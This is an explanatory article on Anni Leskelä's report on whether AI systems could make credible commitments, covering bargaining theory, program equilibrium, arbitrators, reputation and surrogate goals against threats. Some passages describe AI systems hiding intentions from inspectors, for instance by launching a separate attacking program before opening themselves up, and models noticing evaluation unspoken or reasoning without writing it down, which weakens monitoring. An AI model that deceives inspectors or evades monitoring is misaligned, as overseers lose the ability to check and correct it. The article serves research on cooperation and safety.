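# Commitment and credibility among AI systems: Anni Leskelä's analysis and related work on bargaining failure at the Center on Long-Term Risk

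## Why credible commitment matters when no one can enforce agreements

A promise or threat is credible when its recipient believes that its maker will carry it out. Credibility is a central subject of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and it matters most where nobody can enforce agreements. People and companies can usually take a broken contract to court, which is part of why a signed contract is believable. States have no comparable authority over them, and powerful AI systems might one day be in the same position.

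In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020), Anni Leskelä asked whether powerful AI systems could make commitments that others would believe. Leskelä was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research organisation that works on reducing the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering. A multipolar scenario is a future with several powerful AI systems, where none can dominate the rest and no authority can enforce law on them all. These systems are transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the course of civilisation.

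Such systems could conflict with one another without being hostile to people. Leskelä points out that human goals contradict one another, and that two systems that both broadly follow human values could come to favour different outcomes because their work and histories differ. Other systems might be badly aligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers never intended. Either way, they would have to bargain, and bargaining can fail. A bargaining failure is an outcome, such as a war, that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached.

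Leskelä investigates whether and how AI systems could make credible commitments to each other. The report touches on the effects of such commitments only tentatively, and mostly sets aside whether an AI system could make credible commitments to humans.

### The discarded steering wheel

Leskelä illustrates commitment with the standard example, the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each must either swerve or drive on. The payoffs used here are invented. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 (in pride, say) and the other gains 1. If both drive on, they crash and lose 10 each.

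Suppose a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability *s*. The driver's expected payoff is *s* − 10(1 − *s*) from driving on and −(1 − *s*) from swerving. Driving on is therefore better only if the driver is more than 90% sure that the other will swerve.

Now one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in plain view. The other driver can swerve and lose 1, or drive on and lose 10 for certain, and so swerves. The first driver has won by giving up an option. This looks odd, since a person deciding alone is never worse off for having an extra option, which they can always ignore. In chicken the lost option changes what the other driver expects, and through that what the other driver does. Being seen is therefore essential. A driver who quietly drops the wheel under the seat gives up the chance to avoid a crash and gets nothing in return. (If both drivers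 throw out their wheels at the same moment they crash, which is the problem of incompatible commitments.)

Leskelä calls this kind of device a commitment mechanism, a way of binding oneself to a future action so that others can see and believe the commitment.

### Agreements and threats

Leskelä, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work, notes that credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone but can also make threats more effective.

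In a made-up example, a threatener demands 3 units from a target and threatens damage that would make the target lose 10 and the threatener lose 1. Once the target has refused, the threatener would gain nothing by doing the damage and would lose 1, so a target who thinks this through will refuse. If the threatener first sets up a machine that does the damage automatically on refusal, and the target can see how the machine works, then giving up 3 is better for the target than losing 10. Two honest traders could use a similar machine to guarantee that each delivers what the other has paid for.

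AI systems with a greater power to commit would not obviously make the world better. Leskelä observes that making threats more feasible could destroy a lot of value for almost any set of goals, and that this matters especially to people if some of the threatened systems are at least partly aligned with human aims.

### How the lack of commitment can cause a war

Leskelä draws on standard theories of international relations to explain how commitment supports peace. As Leskelä summarises them, these theories hold that states cannot avoid conflict indefinitely primarily because they have no reliable way to commit to peace, even when they would all prefer it. Leskelä cites, among others, the political scientist Robert Powell, who has analysed war as a commitment problem. The problem is easiest to see when one side is growing stronger.

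Suppose two rivals, A and B, both want a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. Today each would win with probability 0.5, so fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. But B is growing stronger and by tomorrow would win with probability 0.8, so fighting then would be worth 0.7 to B and only 0.1 to A.

If A waits, B will accept no less than 0.7 of the territory, because B could get that much by fighting. That leaves A with at most 0.3, but A can get 0.4 by attacking today.

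B can foresee this and would like to prevent it. Suppose B promises today that A may keep 0.45 of the territory for good. Both would be better off, with A getting 0.45 instead of 0.4 and B getting 0.55 instead of 0.4. B may even intend to keep the promise. But A knows that tomorrow B will be able to get 0.7 and nobody will be able to hold B to 0.55. So A fights now, and the fight destroys 0.2 that they could have shared.

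A goes to war because of the size of the shift in power, even though both sides know every number and the territory is perfectly divisible. A prefers to fight whenever B's chance of winning is set to rise by more than the two sides' combined war costs (here, a rise of 0.3 against costs of 0.2). If B's chance were going to rise only to 0.65, B would settle for 0.55 tomorrow and A could get as much as 0.45 by waiting, so they could divide the territory peacefully without any promise.

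Besides risking war, states that cannot trust each other's promises keep spending on arms races and other preparations for hostility, and they forgo trade that binding contracts would have made safe. Leskelä thinks a multipolar AI scenario could resemble international relations in these respects, but that AI systems could avoid these problems if they are much better able to commit than humans are.

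### The report's place in CLR's work

Failed bargaining could cause extreme suffering if it leads an agent to do harm on purpose, for example by carrying out a threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that some of the largest risks of suffering on a cosmic scale involve such deliberate harm, and it regards designing AI systems to be more cooperative as one of the most promising ways to reduce those risks. It lists the inability to commit credibly to a negotiated agreement among the factors that could lead intelligent agents into conflict.

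Jesse Clifton set out the programme for this work in the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. CLR first published the agenda at the end of 2019 but now calls it its 2020 agenda. It covers technical and governance measures against conflict between transformative AI systems, with separate sections on credibility and peaceful bargaining mechanisms. Leskelä contributed notes for the part on commitment and transparency, which includes questions about the downsides of a greater ability to commit and which features of that ability lead to good outcomes. Leskelä's own report is about the prior question of whether AI systems would have this ability at all.

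The report exists in two versions. The one on the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) website is undated, but the site's *Research* page lists it under 2020. The other appeared on the online forum LessWrong as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*. It must have been posted between 1 and 8 December 2020, because CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, published on 8 December, already lists it, and *EA Organization Updates December 2020*, a monthly round-up of news from charities and research groups, links to it as one of three posts CLR researchers published that month.

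The argument is the same in the CLR and LessWrong texts. The LessWrong text acknowledges comments from two more people, Anthony DiGiovanni and Caspar Oesterheld, so it is probably the later version. It is also a little more guarded. The CLR text says that a mixture of well-aligned and badly aligned systems can end in disaster unless they reach stable agreements, while the LessWrong text says only that such agreements might avert some of the worst cases. The LessWrong text also omits the remark about threats destroying value for almost any set of goals.

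In both versions, Leskelä announces plans to examine the consequences of credible commitments more thoroughly, to look at whether AI systems built from strongly separate modules could be competitive, and to study how cooperation holds up when only some agents can communicate credibly with each other. This follow-up seems never to have appeared, at least under Leskelä's name. In February 2026, Leskelä's author page on LessWrong listed only this post, and the corresponding page at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed only the report. CLR continued to publish work on commitment by other people, such as DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2022 paper on games in which players can make commitments and reveal information conditionally.

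### What "commitment ability" means

Leskelä's central term, commitment ability, means an agent's power to give others a picture of its future behaviour that "matches its own model of itself, or its genuine intentions". The picture may be probabilistic (the agent will very likely keep the deal) or conditional (the agent will disarm if the other side does). This is broader than removing one's own options, which is how most people would describe commitment.

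Leskelä acknowledges that this definition departs from the usual understanding of commitment, but prefers it because it captures a broader transparency that matters in bargaining. Under this definition, an agent with steady intentions that everybody can read has a high commitment ability even if it has never bound itself to anything. The driver who drops the wheel under the seat can no longer steer, but has conveyed nothing. An agent can also be mistaken about what it will do, and Leskelä holds that these errors should ideally be small enough not to affect the bargaining much.

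Transparency alone would not have prevented the war between A and B. If B were an opportunist and A could read its intentions perfectly, A would see that B is going to demand 0.7 tomorrow and would still attack. Transparency would be enough if B were the kind of agent that keeps its word even at a loss. An opportunistic B therefore has to change what it will do tomorrow and also let A see the change. Leskelä's definition is mainly about whether others can see what an agent will do, and the separate term "commitment mechanism" covers what binds the agent to do it.

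In a footnote, Leskelä concedes that some cases satisfy the definition but violate the spirit of commitment. An agent could describe its own intentions truthfully but knowingly omit a relevant fact about the world, or a process it started earlier that is no longer part of it. For example, a system with no plan to attack could open itself to inspection a day after releasing a separate program that will attack on its own.

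Leskelä thinks it would be impossibly strict to close this loophole by requiring that agents hide no interesting information when they make a commitment. Even tiny differences between two agents' beliefs could matter, in ways that nobody could predict or that would take too much work to map. The definition therefore keeps the loophole, which a clever agent could exploit and which reappears in several of the methods Leskelä goes on to examine.

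### Three tests for any approach

Leskelä examines broad approaches to commitment and proposes three properties for judging them. These approaches are general frameworks that agents could use to assess and increase their own and each other's ability to commit.

The first is general programmability, which means that an approach should work for a wide range of commitments and contracts. Many commitments are easy only because of lucky circumstances. In Leskelä's example, lending an expensive camera to a sibling is less risky than lending it to a stranger, because siblings will keep dealing with each other. Similarly, a mountain range or a river can make a particular military strategy believable. One reader objected on LessWrong that people trust siblings mainly because siblings care about them. That may well be right, but the requirement still applies, since affection is no easier to produce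 on demand than a shared future. Leskelä grants that such limited commitments could still greatly influence events, but they are little help in predicting a future whose details nobody knows yet.

An approach should also depend as little as possible on a particular architecture, or basic design, of an AI system. A method that works only for systems whose goals are written as a compact formula is of little use if developers build something else. Alternatively, Leskelä would accept an approach that fits well with where AI development seems to be heading.

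Finally, verifying a promise takes resources that the agents could have spent on other things, and if checking takes more than the agreement is worth, they won't make the agreement. Leskelä also asks that these resource requirements scale favorably, so that an approach remains practical as the systems and their dealings grow.

Throwing away the steering wheel takes little effort and any onlooker understands what it means, but its range is narrow because it can express only one commitment. It doesn't help a driver who wants to promise to swerve if the other driver does. Before discussing the candidates for AI systems, Leskelä warns that none of them obviously satisfies these tests.

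## How AI systems could verify or guarantee each other's promises

If two AI systems could read each other's source code, neither would have to trust the other's promises without checking them. Leskelä notes that early discussions of AI safety often assumed AI systems would be able to do this. Many people then expected advanced AI to come from a theory of how intelligence works, which might have made its design elegant and easy for any similarly intelligent agent to read.

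### Programs that read each other

The formal version of this idea is program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004. The easiest example to follow is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 2.

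Each player could instead hand the decision to a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One such program is "cooperate if and only if your code equals mine". If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If only one player submits it, that program defects and the other player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even though the players meet only once and nobody enforces it.

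This program is brittle, because an extra space in one copy would make both programs defect. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier one in 2018. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two programs of this type cooperate even if their code looks different, and the 5% chance stops them from simulating each other forever. A program that always defects against this one would get 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1, which is less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

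Programs like these can express almost any conditional promise, so they do very well on the first of Leskelä's three tests, general programmability. Agents whose goals are compact formulas could go further and merge their goals, an idea Leskelä credits to Wei Dai. Each would adopt the same weighted combination of both goals, and so would have little reason to betray the other.

### Systems too messy to read

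The second test, low dependence on a particular architecture, is the problem. When Leskelä wrote in 2020, most progress in AI came from training systems in larger and more complex environments, and less came from understanding intelligence. Training produces a neural network, a huge array of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and someone who has all the numbers still doesn't know what the system will do in a given negotiation. Two such systems might understand each other even less well than people do, because humans share an evolutionary history and have strong adaptations for social life, while independently trained AI systems may share very little. Leskelä, who credits this point to Richard Ngo, concludes that humans could be much better at credibility than AI systems that surpass them in other ways.

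The problem might be temporary. Superhuman systems could work out the foundations of intelligence and rebuild their own minds in a simpler form, especially if being readable let them trade more. AI systems would then start out poor at making commitments and become good at it later. But a simple principle can have many complicated implementations, so a mind built on one might still be unreadable.

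Leskelä also considers modular minds, whose parts others could inspect one at a time. A small negotiating module would be easier to check than a whole mind, but Leskelä doubts that an effective agent's reasoning would divide so neatly into modules. A system could also feed its honest negotiating module false information about its plans, so that the module sincerely made promises the system as a whole did not intend to keep.

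Even a perfectly readable agent could have tampered with its surroundings before letting others inspect it, which is the loophole in Leskelä's definition of commitment ability. Checking all of the agent's relevant earlier actions could easily be too expensive to pass the third test, economic viability.

### What researchers can read in today's models

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, gives some evidence on how transparent AI systems could become to each other. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to fully understand how its models work, but it now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al. 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious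 reverse-engineering. These decisions fit Leskelä's doubts about full understanding, though they do not prove that it is impossible.

Methods for partly reading a model's internal activity are improving. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured much of that activity. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention this.

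A bargaining partner would want to see unspoken beliefs like these. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. The method also starts from copies of the model under study, so a system could let a rival read it this way only by handing over a working copy of itself.

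Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, and other systems can monitor that text, but this easy source of evidence is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

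A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, suggested a method that doesn't require interpreting the systems. Two neural networks could give each other their code, and each could run the other in made-up situations, including some where it has a chance to betray its partner. This would work for messy systems and for many kinds of promise. The simulated system might guess that it is in a simulation, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in some of the cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. Suspicion alone would not ruin the method, because a system that cannot tell a real temptation from a simulated one has to behave well in both. The method fails when the system can tell them apart, and real situations with very high stakes may be hard to fake.

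### Proving which system is acting

Another commenter was more optimistic than Leskelä about inspecting trained networks, and thought it might be easier to examine a network than to hide intentions in it. The commenter had once thought this was pointless because an agent could pass inspection and then modify itself or hand over to a successor. But in some situations, the agent could commit in advance to using the network its partner had inspected, for example through a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain.

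Part of the necessary technology now exists. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove cryptographically that this model produced each response. An AI system that used such proofs could not show its partner an honest network and then secretly use a different one to bargain. The proofs don't show what the network intends, so the partner would still have to inspect or test it. They also cover only the responses that come with a proof, and the AI system's owner could separately run a second system.

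FlashProve is a prototype, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. That might be acceptable for a few messages that settle a major agreement, but hardly for everyday trade.

### A shared arbitrator

In Leskelä's second approach, several agents of similar ability that cannot verify each other's promises directly build a far more capable system together, probably one with vastly more computing power. The system examines an agent that wants to make a promise and tells the others whether the promise is sincere. Because the agents build it together, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it.

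This arbitrator only reports on the intentions it finds and does not punish anyone. A central power that could punish every agent would end the multipolar scenario. Agents with unusual preferences might also accept this kind of arbitrator more readily than one that imposes laws, since they would only have to expect some benefit from being able to make voluntary commitments. But reporting B's intentions could not have prevented the earlier war over territory if B was an opportunist.

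Leskelä suggests three ways AI systems could get an arbitrator. AI companies or safety organisations could set one up before it is needed. AI systems could build one themselves, if they can already communicate well enough to organise the project. A single agent that happens to be unusually credible could also arbitrate in return for resources and security.

The arbitrator would have to be more capable than its subjects, but how much more is unclear. Leskelä points out that humans, whose brains have tens of billions of neurons, still mostly cannot explain the behaviour of the roundworm *C. elegans* from a map of its 302 neurons. An arbitrator might therefore have to rely partly on indirect signs, such as an agent's origins and history or small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

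One LessWrong commenter questioned the comparison with the worm. Researchers have the worm's wiring diagram but, as far as the commenter knew, not the strengths of its connections, which they would need to run the network. An arbitrator would have the AI's complete network, so the worm is a weak analogy. However, researchers have every number in their own AI models and still cannot fully explain them.

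The arbitrator passes the first two tests, since it could examine many kinds of promise from many kinds of system, but the resources it needs are a serious problem. It has to keep growing as the systems it examines improve, and they will support it only while the extra agreements it makes possible are worth more than the resources it uses. Eventually there may be too little left to gain. Leskelä thinks this might be harmless, because if failures were still common, there would still be a lot to gain by preventing them. On this view, the systems need an arbitrator mainly during an unstable early period. The argument depends on old promises staying reliable once nobody is checking them, which is doubtful if the balance of power keeps shifting.

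A commenter also asked whether building an arbitrator amounts to creating a singleton, a single power at the top of the world order. The arbitrator would only inspect other systems, which partly answers the question. But it would still be the most capable system in existence, and the main thing keeping it from ruling would be that it has no goals of its own. The systems it inspects cannot even read each other, so they could not confirm this by reading the arbitrator and would have to trust what they saw while building it.

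### Networks of trust

Using trust that already exists could take fewer resources. In Leskelä's example, agents A and B trust each other because they share many modules, and B and C trust each other because of their shared history. A and C are too different to trust each other directly, but they can verify an agreement through B. Larger networks could contain longer chains of trust, and agents could sell each other evaluation services.

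Leskelä suggests using the Myerson value, a rule for sharing the gains from cooperation when only some players can communicate, to analyse what B might earn. It builds on the Shapley value, which is the average value a player adds on joining a group, taken over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time.

Suppose only a deal between A and C creates value, and it is worth 1. If they can communicate only through B, the deal becomes possible when the last of the three joins, and that player gets credit for the full 1. The three players can join in six orders, and each comes last in two of them, so each gets 1/3 on average. If A and C trust each other directly, B adds nothing and gets 0, and A and C get 1/2 each.

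So B has a reason to act as a go-between, but also a reason to keep A and C from learning to trust each other. If a fourth agent, D, could also connect A and C, B would add value only by joining after both of them but before D. That happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so competition from D would reduce B's share to 1/12. D would also get 1/12, and A and C would get 5/12 each.

The approach does not depend on any particular design, and it could require few resources. But a chain becomes less reliable with each added link. If each link is 90% reliable and the links fail independently, a chain of five is only about 59% reliable. The network cannot create trust where none exists. Leskelä calls the connection to realistic scenarios shaky because the links depend mostly on how similar the agents are and what history they share, although developers could deliberately create more links.

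### Automatic devices

An agent that others cannot understand can still make a credible commitment by handing it to a simple device. Leskelä's main example is the system that the Soviet Union apparently built during the Cold War to launch a nuclear counterattack based on sensor readings, with minimal human involvement. A company that makes an irreversible investment, or an army that mobilises troops at great expense, binds itself in a similar way. Outsiders do not have to understand the agent behind the device if they know the device exists and can see how it works. Leskelä remarks that the Soviet government, oddly, told outsiders little about its system.

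Simple devices do badly on general programmability because they can carry out "if attacked, strike back", but probably not a detailed trade agreement with exceptions for unforeseen events. False alarms can also trigger them. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported American missile launches after misreading sunlight reflected off clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A fully automatic system would have had nobody to make that judgement. If the chance of a false trigger is 1% each year, the chance of at least one over 50 years is about 39%. Leskelä expects the right trigger to be harder to choose when the other parties are unfamiliar kinds of AI. A clever agent could also arrange the surroundings so that a device that looks genuine never goes off.

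Blockchains have made some automatic commitments more flexible. Two traders can lock money into a program that pays out when it receives certain information, and neither can easily take the money back. Sun, Crapis and colleagues write in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that cryptographic devices of this general kind already coordinate automated agents with millions to billions of dollars at stake. This is better evidence than a thought experiment because the agents face opponents with strong incentives to cheat. But Sun and colleagues also describe weaknesses in privacy and integrity, and ways for users and intermediaries to manipulate the outcome. A program on a blockchain also controls only what is recorded there, and it would need outside information to determine whether, for example, an army has disarmed.

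### Reputation when the stakes rise

Agents that expect to meet again can keep promises simply because breaking them would cost future business. Let *g* be the one-time gain from breaking a promise and *b* the benefit, in each later round, of still being trusted. Let *δ* be a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next round counts compared with the present one. It is lower if the agent is impatient or if there may not be a next round. The future benefits of being trusted are worth *δb* + *δ*²*b* + *δ*³*b* and so on, which adds up to *δb*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the promise pays as long as

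*δb*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *g*.

With *b* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, the left side is 9, so the agent will keep its word when breaking it would gain 5 but break it when the gain rises to 20. Its partners can learn little from a perfect record up to that point, because an opportunist would have behaved just as well. Leskelä adds that future dealings may become less likely as the stakes rise, since the winner of a contest for expansion might wipe out everybody else. If *δ* falls to 0.5, the agent will keep its word only when the gain from breaking it is 1 or less.

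A LessWrong commenter replied that honesty at low stakes could regain its value as evidence, because fewer dishonest agents will bother with it once it convinces nobody, and those who remain honest will then be more believable. For example, if half of all agents are reliable and every opportunist imitates them, an agent with an honest record has a 50% chance of being reliable. If only a quarter of the opportunists do so, the chance rises to 80%. This works only if opportunists lose something by imitating reliable agents. In the example above, continued trade makes honesty at low stakes worthwhile for opportunists, so they have no reason to stop.

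The same commenter suggested that agents could use their early dealings to arrange to settle important matters in many small steps. In the example, an exchange with a single temptation of 20 becomes safe if the agents can split it into ten steps with a temptation of 2 each and they expect to keep trading afterwards. A surprise attack can't be divided in this way, though a payment or a disarmament programme might be.

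The commenter also wondered how reputation would work among very different minds. In principle, agents could come to treat constant lies about small things as a sign of honesty about large ones. Humans find it hard to switch between honesty and lying, so their small acts of honesty are informative, but AI systems may not share that trait.

Reputation requires no special architecture and little inspection, but agents can't easily build more of it when they need it, and it is weakest where a broken promise would do the most damage. An agent that valued keeping its word for its own sake would be safer to deal with. Leskelä notes that others could not observe this value directly, but they might be able to trace its origin, for instance if they knew how the agent had developed.

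## Delegates and surrogate goals

An agent that cannot make a believable promise can sometimes appoint someone who would want to keep it. Economists call this strategic delegation. A principal, such as a company's owner, appoints a delegate, such as a manager, whose rewards differ from the principal's goals.

In an invented example, a company earns 5 if no rival enters its market, 2 if a rival enters and they share it, and 0 if it fights the rival in a price war. The rival earns 2 from sharing, loses 1 in a price war and gets 0 by staying out. Once the rival has entered, an owner who wants profit will share, earning 2 instead of 0. The rival can work this out, so it enters. But a manager whose pay depends on market share would rather fight than give up customers. A rival that knows about this manager stays out, and the owner earns 5 without fighting.

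Leskelä traces the formal version to the economist John Vickers, who in 1985 modelled the appointment of delegates as a game played before the main one. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd found that the best way to distort a manager's incentives depends on the type of competition. When companies compete by choosing how much to produce, owners reward managers for output as well as profit. When companies sell differing products and compete on price, owners reward profit but penalise output.

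Delegation can also backfire when everyone uses it. Suppose two companies have no production costs and the market price is 10 minus their combined output. Without delegates, each earns about 11.1. If only one owner pays a manager partly by sales volume, that owner can earn 12.5, but if both do, each earns only 8.

Leskelä raises an objection from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that others must already believe in the delegate's altered incentives. The rival has to know the terms of the manager's contract and be sure that the owner won't quietly change them. A delegate as complex as the AI system that deploys it may be just as hard to understand. The system could train a delegate for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training. But someone also has to enforce the deal afterwards, and Leskelä expects enforcement to require a more generally capable agent.

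### Alice, Bob and the platinum sphere

The market-share manager wins at the rival's expense. A surrogate goal also changes what a delegate wants, but it is meant to make threats harmless if they are carried out, without changing either side's bargaining position. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

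In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob threatens to kill her unless she pays. Alice therefore gives herself a new goal: to prevent anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she cares about this enough, Bob can threaten to create the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, the sphere will exist but Alice will still be alive.

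Alice can still lose money. Suppose Bob demands 3, Alice gives in 80% of the time, and Bob carries out his threat half the time when she refuses. If dying counts as a loss of 100, her average loss is 12.4, with 2.4 from payments and 10 from the risk of death. A surrogate goal that works perfectly removes the risk of death, but Alice still loses 2.4 in payments. Baumann acknowledges that extortionists could still gain resources and power this way, and suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences.

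### What the new goal has to do

A surrogate goal should not interfere with Alice's other goals. Platinum spheres of that exact size hardly ever occur, so she can normally ignore them. A more elegant option is a dormant goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat. But then Alice needs a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade offers, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

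The new goal also has to draw threats away from the old one. "Prevent murder" would be a bad choice because a death threat would target both goals at once. Even with unrelated goals, Bob might threaten Alice's life and the sphere together to maximize the pressure on her. Baumann therefore suggests a goal without an upper limit, such as one where larger spheres are worse, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening a bigger sphere.

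Bob must believe that Alice has the goal. If she has adopted it but he thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten her life as before, which leaves her no worse off than if she had done nothing. Once Alice cares about the sphere, she has a reason to hide that she does, because revealing it invites threats. It is therefore easier to announce the change before making it, or to build the goal into an AI system from the start.

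Finally, Baumann argues that the change should not affect how attractive threats are to Bob. If it makes them less attractive, Bob may punish Alice for adopting it by targeting her original goals. If it makes them more attractive, she invites extortion. The sphere might fail this test, since it would contain roughly 880 kg of platinum, and changes in mining technology could alter its cost. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the original, or a rule that picks a suitable goal for the circumstances.

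In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni specifies that Alice should be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat (the sphere) as to an equally credible default threat (her death) that would be very slightly worse for Bob to carry out. This gives Bob a small reason to make the surrogate threat and almost no reason to demand more. Only Alice's responses to threats have to change, so she could do this without caring about platinum.

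If she does come to care about it, she has a reason to adopt a second surrogate goal in the same way, or to delete the first. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and argued that it fails because the new goals are unstable in this way. Baumann thinks Alice could also make herself care about keeping her new goals. An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses the best overall policy instead of the best action at each moment, so it might not need to change its goals. It would take threats about the sphere seriously because that is the best policy for staying alive.

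A surrogate goal may fail to deflect threats when other people share the original goal. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative chooses a different surrogate goal, a threat to create Alice's sphere puts pressure only on Alice, and Bob may prefer the death threat. Baumann proposes that everyone match original goals to surrogate goals so that similar original goals get similar surrogates, but it is unclear how they would agree on the matching. Some might also cheat by picking an unusual surrogate goal that attracts fewer threats.

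### When the threatener knows more

In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), Baumann identifies private information as a major obstacle. Alice may not know how difficult each threat would be for Bob, so a surrogate goal that looks like the better target to her may look worse to him. She can compensate by making threats against the surrogate goal easier for him, but this strengthens his bargaining position.

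*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this. Let *T* be Alice's loss if Bob carries out the default threat and *p* the probability that he does. If Bob prefers the surrogate threat with probability *q*, the surrogate goal reduces Alice's expected loss by *pTq*.

To estimate what she loses in return, Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of both sides' gains over having no deal. If carrying out the threat would cost Bob *C*, he can extract

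*R* = *α*(*T* − *C*)/2,

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how credible the threat is. Each unit by which the surrogate threat is cheaper for Bob therefore lets him extract *α*/2 more.

Suppose the surrogate threat has an extra cost for Bob that only he knows, equally likely to be anything from −20 to +20. If Alice makes the surrogate threat 10 cheaper for Bob, he prefers it whenever the extra cost is below 10, which is 75% of the time. The table shows the results when *α* is 1 and *pT* is 16 (for example, a 1.6% chance of losing 1,000).

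| How much cheaper Alice makes the surrogate threat | Threats deflected | Harm avoided | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 75% | 12.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 100% | 16.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

Here Alice does better by leaving a quarter of the threats undeflected than by conceding enough to deflect them all. If the threatened harm were much larger, she would do better to deflect them all. Baumann's own example uses bell curves, which have no upper limit, so no concession deflects every threat.

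Baumann also says that for some values no surrogate goal would be worthwhile. This claim seems too strong for the model as it stands, because a surrogate threat that Bob rarely prefers gives him almost no extra leverage but still deflects a few threats.

Even when Bob has no secrets, uncertainty can lead a threatener to target his original goal instead of the surrogate. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, considers a threatener who gets a utility of 1 − 1/*x* from threatening a goal with vulnerability *x*, and who therefore badly wants to avoid targets that turn out to be nearly invulnerable. Suppose the original goal has a known vulnerability of 4, which gives a utility of 0.75. If the surrogate goal is equally likely to have a vulnerability of 1 or of some huge number, the expected utility of threatening it is below 0.5, so the threatener will choose the original goal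 however large that number is. Threateners who like risk would do the opposite, and Baumann doesn't claim to know which case is more realistic.

### A goal that leaves no trace

Observers learn about an agent's values largely by watching what it does. Alice avoids danger every day, so Bob has plenty of evidence that she wants to live. If her surrogate goal works as intended, she never does anything about platinum spheres, and Bob has no such evidence that she cares about them. To convince him, she could spend money on preventing spheres, but then the surrogate goal would interfere with her other goals.

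Baumann proposes solving this by building AI systems whose goals everyone can see. Trained neural networks are hard to interpret, so this again raises the problem of identifying their goals. But a developer might be able to prove that a system was given a surrogate goal in training, even if nobody can find the goal inside it.

A longer version of Baumann's essay, also titled *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that people often infer an individual's goals from those of the whole population. In a fight, your opponent assumes you don't want a punch in the face because nobody does. If you say you would mind a light tap on the chest even more, your opponent won't believe you unless many other people share this preference. A punch can also knock you out and stop you from fighting back, an effect that is hard to reproduce with a tap on the chest.

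### Would the target bargain harder?

Vojta Kovarik's 2021 post, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among articles on surrogate goals, focuses on a different problem. A surrogate goal is supposed to leave bargaining unchanged, but people have less reason to give in to a threat if they know that carrying it out will do no harm.

In Kovarik's example, a merchant sends out caravans, and bandits rob them. The caravan's guards have promised to treat harmless weapons exactly like real ones. The merchant decides whether to tell the guards to give in or resist, and the bandits decide which weapons to bring. The merchant's payoff comes first in each cell.

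| | Real weapons | Harmless weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

At first the bandits use real weapons, the guards give in, and both sides get 3. The bandits do better with harmless weapons whatever the merchant decides. But once they switch, the merchant gets 9 by resisting and only 4 by giving in. The merchant therefore tells the guards to resist, and the bandits end up with −1. Bandits who foresee this will commit to real weapons if they can do so visibly, so the dangerous threats remain.

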